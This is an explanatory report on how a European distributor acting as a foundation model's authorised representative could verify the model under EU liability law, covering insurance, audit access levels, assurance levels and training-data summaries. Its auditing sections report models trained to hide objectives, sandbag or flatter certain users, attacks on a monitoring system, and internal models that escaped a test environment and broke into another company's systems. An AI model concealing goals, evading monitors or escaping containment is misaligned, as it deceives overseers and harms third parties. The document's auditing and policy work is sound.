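# What a third party that accepts liability for a foundation model could verify

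## Who takes on liability for a foundation model, and what they must find out

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and built into many products, such as chat assistants, coding tools and customer service lines. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", and *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) treats the two terms as interchangeable. The company that trained the model is its developer ("provider" in EU law).

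When a foundation model causes harm, the developer may have to pay, and so may intermediaries, which are parties other than the developer that accept legal liability for the harm. An insurer may have sold a policy that covers the claim. A reseller may have promised to indemnify its customers, which means paying if someone sues them over what the model did. In the EU, an importer or an authorised representative (a firm inside the Union that a foreign developer appoints to act for it) can owe compensation by statute, even if it promised the victim nothing. Most of what intermediaries know about the model comes from the developer. A representation is a formal statement of fact by the developer that the intermediary has not checked. An intermediary that accepts liability on the basis of representations alone is relying on the developer to be honest and to know its own model well.

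Suppose a developer outside the EU wants to sell its newest model to European businesses, and offers a contract to a software distributor in Rotterdam with two hundred employees. The distributor would serve as the developer's authorised representative and resell access to the model with an indemnity for customers. In return it would get a fee, a thick file of documents, and use of the model through the same interface that customers have. The distributor must decide whether to sign, and what it wants to see first.

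How much an intermediary should check depends partly on whether it can limit what it pays. An insurer can choose its clients, write exclusions and set a maximum payout. A reseller can limit its indemnity too, but if it promises customers more than the developer promised it, it may recover little from the developer. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. The large vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for bodily injury, defamation or discrimination, or against regulatory penalties. If the Rotterdam firm paid €2 million in fees last year and owes a customer €10 million over a defamatory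 output, such a cap leaves it €8 million short.

An auditor differs from all of these because it examines the model and gives an opinion for a fee, but somebody else ordinarily compensates the victim if that opinion is wrong. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that checkers whom developers choose and pay, including the state-licensed verifiers in several US bills, have a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that underprices a risk has to pay the resulting claims. Weil acknowledges that for a catastrophe larger than the insurer's capital, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

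### What a representative must verify

Article 54 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording.

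The mandate must empower the representative to do four things:

- verify that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and has fulfilled all its obligations under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market;
- give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, the information needed to demonstrate compliance when it makes a reasoned request;
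- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model.

If the representative considers, or has reason to consider, that the developer is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The developer of an open-source model with public weights does not need a representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

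The first of the four tasks is by far the largest, because "all obligations" covers many duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

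By opening the file, a representative can confirm that documentation exists, but not that security is adequate or that a mitigation works. Article 54 does not specify how the representative must verify these things or how confident it must be, and it gives the representative no express right to inspect the model. The developer need only "enable" the representative to perform the tasks in the mandate, so what the Rotterdam firm can check in practice depends heavily on what it negotiates into the mandate before signing. The termination duty also discourages thorough checks, since a representative that checks thoroughly is more likely to find a reason to resign and so lose the fee.

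Fines do little to correct this. The penalties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* apply to the developer and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The representative's exposure to victims' claims comes from a different law.

### When an importer or representative must pay

That law is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). After a correction in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 8, if the manufacturer of a defective product or component is based outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. The old rules already made importers liable, and the directive adds authorised representatives, as Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability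 Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes. The aim is to give an injured person someone in the EU to claim against.

A foundation model probably counts as a product under the Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive's definition of a product includes software, and a recital extends this to AI systems and to software that customers use through the cloud. Neither the definition nor the recital names general-purpose models. The natural reading is that a model sold on its own is software and a model built into something else is a component, but the rules are too new for any court to have tested this. On the same reading, a representative appointed under Article 54 fits the directive's definition of an authorised representative, since it acts for the manufacturer under a written mandate.

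The two laws define "importer" differently. In the AI Act, the word covers those who bring in AI systems but not those who bring in models alone, as the definitions reproduced by Mishcon de Reya show. In the directive, an importer is anyone who places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If the Rotterdam firm is the first to supply the model in the EU, it could therefore be an importer under the directive even though it is not one under the AI Act. It could also become a manufacturer by selling the model under its own brand or by substantially modifying it outside the developer's control. Hacker and Holweg argue that fine-tuning a model heavily enough counts as substantial modification.

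Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so businesses must rely on other law. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A user whose diagnosed depression is worsened by a chatbot could therefore have a claim against the Rotterdam firm under the directive. If a hallucinated contract clause costs a company a deal, the directive gives the company no claim, although the firm's own indemnity might cover the loss.

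Within that range the liability is severe:

- It does not depend on fault, and careful checking is not on the list of defences. The nearest defence applies where the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is a test of what was discoverable and takes no account of how hard the firm looked.
- A firm can usually escape by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails where the defect lies in software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The Rotterdam firm could check one version of the model thoroughly and then answer for an update it never saw.
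- No contract can limit the liability towards the injured person.
- Where several parties are liable, the claimant can recover the whole sum from one of them. Freshfields, a law firm, makes the same point about the provider of an AI component and the maker of the finished product. The party that pays can then pursue the others under national law, but the ban on contractual limits protects only the victim, so a cap in the firm's contract with the developer may still apply.

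The rules of evidence give the firm another reason to collect information early. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut these presumptions, but an intermediary that has only sales material will have very little evidence to do so.

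It is uncertain how often any of this will lead to payment. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the previous directive, from 1985, largely ineffective, and points out that the earlier directive produced few cases and fewer successful claims. The Rotterdam firm therefore faces unlimited liability, and nobody can yet estimate how likely it is to have to pay. This is roughly the kind of risk insurers have been declining.

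### How much of this risk insurers have accepted

Until recently most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers and clients tended to assume that they covered it, which the trade calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Some insurers have gone further. CSIS cites a filing by W. R. Berkley that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's mere allegation that AI was used could void the cover.

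More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to press reports that CSIS cites. Insurers with approval may still choose not to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has approval but has said it has no current plan to use its exclusion.

There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per client. Model developers have trouble buying enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while a single copyright settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

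*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of which insurance products cover which AI losses. It lists 55 ways in which AI can cause a loss, from hallucination to a compromised foundation model, and pairs each with 26 insurance products: 14 that offer AI cover, six older lines such as cyber insurance, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings from public material, using language models to help find sources.

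| Position | Pairings | Share of all | Share where the insurer takes a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The 52.7% figure overstates the cover available. The coders counted a peril as covered if a product page named it, whatever the contract might provide. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound, and it measures what insurers state in public, which may differ a good deal from the claims they pay. The choice of products also raises the figure, since more than half of the 26 were included because they offer AI cover. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, is limited to the main lines of corporate insurance and shows far less cover. CSIS reports that of the table's 112 combinations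 of AI risk and policy type, 13 are available, nine are limited and 90 are excluded.

The Leung study's findings on individual perils are more useful to an intermediary than its totals. Intellectual property infringement and hallucination are among the best covered perils. Lack of provenance, meaning no adequate record of where something such as training data came from, falls mostly in the silent category. No product in the study covers a failure of one model that leads to claims from many policyholders at once.

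Insurers seem most willing to cover what they can measure. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model misses an error rate or accuracy target that the insurer and client agreed on for one particular use. In one case, Munich Re had itself evaluated the insured tool, a mortgage screener. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS says the reason is that clients can show an underwriter their data and controls if they control the model, but not if they rent it. The Rotterdam firm would be trying to take on liability for a model it rents.

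### Four properties, three ways of checking

What the firm needs to find out falls under four headings, and the AI Act already obliges the developer to do something about each.

| Property | What the intermediary needs to know | Related duty of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from and under what rights the developer used it | Copyright policy and public summary (Article 53) |
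| Evaluation results | Whether the reported scores are right, and whether they belong to the version on sale | Technical documentation (Article 53) |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could give real help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Evaluation and adversarial testing (Article 55) |
| Safeguards | Whether the filters, account checks and security controls meant to stop misuse or theft work | Risk mitigation and cybersecurity (Article 55) |

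The Article 55 duties apply only to models with systemic risk. For a smaller model, the firm would have to obtain the items in the last two rows by contract.

The firm can check any of these in three ways. It can read documents, which establish what the developer claims and give the firm something to sue on if the claim is false. It can get access to things the developer holds, such as data, logs or the model's internals, and inspect them itself. Or it can test the model by running it on inputs of the firm's own choosing. To check a developer's assurance that it trained on no pirated books, for example, the firm could read the training summary and the licences, search the data for known titles, or try to make the model recite passages from those books. A recited passage would be strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though it could have come from a lawful copy or a quotation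 elsewhere. Failure to recite one would prove little, since a model can train on a book without being able to repeat it.

The tests a firm can run depend on how much access to the model the developer gives it. The Rotterdam firm's draft contract offers the file and the customer interface, which would let the firm read what the developer has written and test the model from the outside.

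## How much access to ask for, and what each level can show

The Rotterdam firm's draft contract offers it the interface that customers use, so it can type in questions and read whatever gets past the developer's filters. Developers sometimes give outside testers much more through structured access, which lets them study a model under controlled conditions without getting a copy. Shevlane wrote about the idea in 2022, and in 2023 Bucknall and Trager examined what access outside researchers need.

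*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a tester can negotiate over: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells it about the model, and how long the tester has.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word of its answer. White-box access covers all the internals: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes to an input or a weight would change the output). It also lets the tester fine-tune the model (train it further).

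Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to several saved versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Output probabilities; sampling controls; fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
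| Information | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | How the developer ran its tests; settings for tools and sampling | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

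The Rotterdam firm's draft contract falls below AL1. A tester with only the customer version cannot tell what the model could do without its filters, and query limits may prevent statistically meaningful results. If the firm asks how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the firm learns that the safeguards held against that wording, but not whether the model could have answered. For everyday faults such as defamation, though, the customer version is the right one to test, because that version will cause the harm.

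Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. They think developers could provide AL2 access today. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The Code's access terms apply to independent external evaluators, so a distributor would have to negotiate for the same access.

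### Whether testing from the outside is enough

Access to a model's output probabilities is a small step up from the customer interface, but it can make rare failures much easier to measure. Suppose that a model, asked about a certain drug, recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000. If the firm asks the question 1,000 times, it has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of never seeing the dangerous dose. If customers ask a million times a year, about 100 of them will see it. With output probabilities, the firm needs far fewer queries, because it can calculate how likely the dangerous dose was within a single answer by multiplying the probabilities of the words that make up the dose. The firm still has to think of the dangerous dose first, and if the model reasons before it answers, the firm also has to repeat the calculation over many different chains of reasoning.

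Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general case against relying on queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round safety training) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

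Casper and colleagues also think that a model's internals can provide a kind of evidence that queries cannot. Their example is a model that might pander to users' politics. A black-box tester can look for a pattern in its answers to conservative and liberal users, while a white-box tester can also check whether its internal state differs according to what users said about their politics. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups using the internal state, that is much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike than finding no pattern in the answers. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models are as good as white-box ones.

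Cathy O'Neil, who does black-box audits at her own company, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for the people who fix it. If a system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons. An auditor who is also paid to fix problems would have a reason to look for fixable ones. To deal with the vast number of possible inputs, she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people, rather than inventing inputs.

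Most of this fits an intermediary's position well, since the Rotterdam firm has to pay if the model injures someone, whatever went on inside the model. But O'Neil's answer to the problem of too many inputs depends on historical records. A hiring tool has one job and a record of past decisions, while a newly released foundation model has no such record and customers will put it to uses that nobody has tried. O'Neil also gets her records from the companies that deploy the system, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would call this "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and internal findings. The draft contract does not give the Rotterdam firm this access. If the developer already sells the model in other countries, the firm could ask for the developer's records of complaints and incidents there.

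Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave unclear whether the firm may fine-tune the model, so the firm should list the operations it wants to perform.

### Experiments with planted faults

One way to test the dispute is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. Marks and colleagues did this in a 2025 experiment, which the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then examined the model with behavioural tests, tools for interpreting its internals, and analysis of its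 training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The Google DeepMind report adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access more than their case for access to weights. With four teams and one model, however, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from other differences between the teams. Training data may also be less useful for finding faults that nobody planted, since it may contain no document that describes them.

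Sheshadri and colleagues then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

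| What the agent could use | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the opening words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

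The three tools with the best results relied on a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by just under four percentage points on models with the strongest training against disclosure.

One planted behaviour shows why the unusual black-box tools worked. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

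The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, which seems like good news for O'Neil, but they did need more than a chat window. A customer interface may not let anyone choose the opening words of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, and the Rotterdam firm should ask for both. These two kinds of access expose far less of the developer's technology than access to weights or activations would.

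A clean result would still prove little. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault of this kind. If a test finds such faults 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8%. If the test finds them 58% of the time instead, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

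These rates may be too high or too low for commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind can leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that arose on its own. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training can also damage the test models, leaving some unable to hold an ordinary conversation. Across 19 small models, a white-box tool that translates a model's internal state into words worked better on the less damaged ones, and its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. White-box tools may therefore do better on an undamaged commercial model than the AuditBench figures suggest.

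Experiments with human investigators cannot settle this yet. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team tried to identify models that deliberately underperform in tests. The researchers still thought people were better at detection than AI agents, but they could not estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models and one team, which could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers.

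### Levels of assurance, and the difference between error and deceit

Access determines what a reviewer could find. An intermediary reading someone else's audit also needs to know how confident the auditor is and what the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

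| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, plus output probabilities; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
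| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; material misrepresentations; major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
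| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

For an intermediary, the most important distinction in this table is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An audit at AAL-2 or below can catch mistakes but will probably miss lies. If an employee of the developer typed 26% where a test had produced 62%, an AAL-2 auditor could find the error by rerunning the test. If the developer had trained a riskier version of the model and kept it out of the records, the same auditor would probably never learn of it, because AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-1 auditors take most of the developer's representations at face value. A firm that relies on either kind of audit still depends on the developer's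 honesty, and needs contract terms that apply if the developer is dishonest.

An honest audit can also mislead when its accurate findings are applied to things it didn't examine. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and several of their examples would worry a distributor. An auditor may examine the flagship model while the developer sells a customised version with weaker guardrails. The developer may add a tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm when a customer builds it into an agent that carries out long chains of actions. The Rotterdam firm knows better than any auditor how its customers use the model, so it makes sense for the firm to spend its own testing budget on those uses.

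A distributor with two hundred employees can hardly pay $1 million to audit each model it resells. It could more realistically ask for the report of an existing audit, along with the assurance level and a list of everything the auditor accepted without checking, and then run its own tests for a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, so a report at a lower level may well come from an auditor the developer paid.

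The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. Gabriel Weil, who has criticised the use of checkers whom developers choose and pay, also contributed. More auditing would give the insurer better information and the evaluators more work, so the case for buying more assurance comes partly from people who would supply it. These interests do not make the levels wrong, and most of the people who understand such audits work in the field.

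### Which levels auditors have reached

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that some very recent assessments were at AAL-1. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases later that year in which evaluators worked inside a developer and briefly had much deeper access. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff of METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

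Charnock, Williams and colleagues do not assign an assurance level to either case, but AAL-2 requires months of work, and both fell well short of that. So did the one-month pilot with four developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All three concerned AI agents that developers use internally, so they bear only indirectly on harm to a customer in Rotterdam. Anthropic's chief executive has since committed to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, which could eventually meet AAL-2's length requirement. OpenAI's chief executive has promised evaluators access like that of employees.

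A developer may also say that its evaluators follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. It is therefore no substitute for AAL-2, where auditors interview staff and compare written policy with what people do.

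### How many days evaluators get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Evaluators have usually had less. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. These are the ones for models released after the Code appeared in July 2025:

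| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

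GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving its first version four weeks before release, although it is unclear whether the access lasted until release day. The list ends in April 2026 and may not represent the industry, because many developers don't disclose an access period.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second one two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, so it declined to give any formal assessment. So if the Rotterdam firm reads in its file that an outside evaluator had access to the model, it should ask how long the access lasted and whether the evaluator reached a conclusion.

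The firm has one advantage over these evaluators. The developer needs a representative before it can sell in the EU, so the firm can ask for its 20 days before signing. How much leverage this gives the firm depends on whether another distributor would sign sooner. Longer testing also increases the risk that the developer changes the model in the meantime and sells a version the firm didn't test.

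### Answering the developer's security objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with output probabilities can sometimes work out details of a model's architecture. A tester who learns how to get past the filters also has information attackers would want. A distributor may worry developers more than a professional evaluator would, because it may also sell rival models.

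Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which a tester can run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The tester can write code against a mock version of the model, and the developer then runs that code on the real one. Some results would still let a clever tester reconstruct parts of the model, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

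Another option is a secure room on the developer's premises, where testers work on the developer's machines and take nothing away without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way. Companies considering a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets could create a conflict of interest. The Rotterdam firm could hire an outside evaluator as its clean team. The evaluator would read the developer's internal test reports and tell the firm what it concluded, how confident it was and what it could not examine. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the developer have only a narrow right to redact the evaluator's report, and that the evaluator state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions.

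Testers have secrets too. If the developer sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, and later scores will look better than they should. A secure enclave can protect both sides. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test in an enclave works:

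1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in it.
2. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator uploads its questions in the same way.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out if the enclave confirms that those parts cannot send data outside.
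5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed should get them.

In a pilot published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on questions that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five sample questions.

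The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. The evaluator knowingly accepted that it could not fully inspect the proprietary code the model used. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave also does not prove that the uploaded model is the one on sale. The main benefit for the Rotterdam firm would be the ability to put the same secret questions to every update, since it may be liable for updates too. According to Trask and colleagues, computing is no longer the main obstacle, and legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort.

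Any of these arrangements will come with a confidentiality agreement. It should expressly allow the firm to meet its duties to the AI Office and the courts, and to show the findings to its own insurer.

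## Checking where the training data came from

A developer that describes its training data as "responsibly sourced" is making several claims about provenance at once. The Rotterdam firm needs to separate them, because evidence for one may be no evidence for another:

- **Sources:** the developer trained on these datasets, websites and user records.
- **Rights:** it obtained them lawfully, and had permission or a legal exception to train on them.
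- **Filtering:** it removed certain material, such as child abuse images or pages whose owners had opted out.
- **Completeness:** it trained on nothing else.

If the developer's file includes a licence for an archive of medical journals, the licence can show that the developer had permission to use the archive, but not that the archive was used to train this model, that the developer removed the retracted papers, or that nobody at the company also downloaded a pirate library of medical textbooks.

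### What the published documents reveal

The firm can start with the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires much more detail about some kinds of data than others. It measures the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
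|---|---|---|
| All data | A size range for each type of content; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion | The mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, meaning those above 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content | Licensors, works and terms |
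| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Quantities |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | Names of models that are not on the market |

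The 3% threshold lets developers leave sizeable datasets unnamed. A developer that used public text datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens need not name any dataset smaller than 150 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated books might come to 25 billion tokens, so the developer could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets.

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the notice rules out a work-by-work check of what went into a model. If the office raises no objection, that is therefore no evidence that the developer left a given book out. The summary can also be out of date, since a developer that keeps training the model may wait up to six months to update the summary unless the change is significant. The first page gives the authorised representative's name and contact details, so a publisher with a complaint can contact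 the Rotterdam firm.

Developers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found, using up to 242 checks on each. One was a Microsoft file that resembled the template but didn't claim to be a summary. Its response to the template's question about public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

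Enforcement began in August 2026, and the large developers have published summaries for many of their models. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that uses the same grading method, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The best grades go mostly to small European projects.

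*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so nobody could look up which pages they had taken. Some of the wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

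A developer can get a good grade by completing the form well, even if it discloses little or its data isn't clean. Bria AI, which makes image models, got high marks for a summary that reports only licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the template asks for relatively little about such data. The Rotterdam firm would still have to see the licences.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers some things that the EU template doesn't. Its list of 12 items, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), includes the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer first used them. In practice the answers are broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's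 disclosure groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships and user data. The firm learns almost nothing from a yes to the copyright question, since most text on the web is under copyright.

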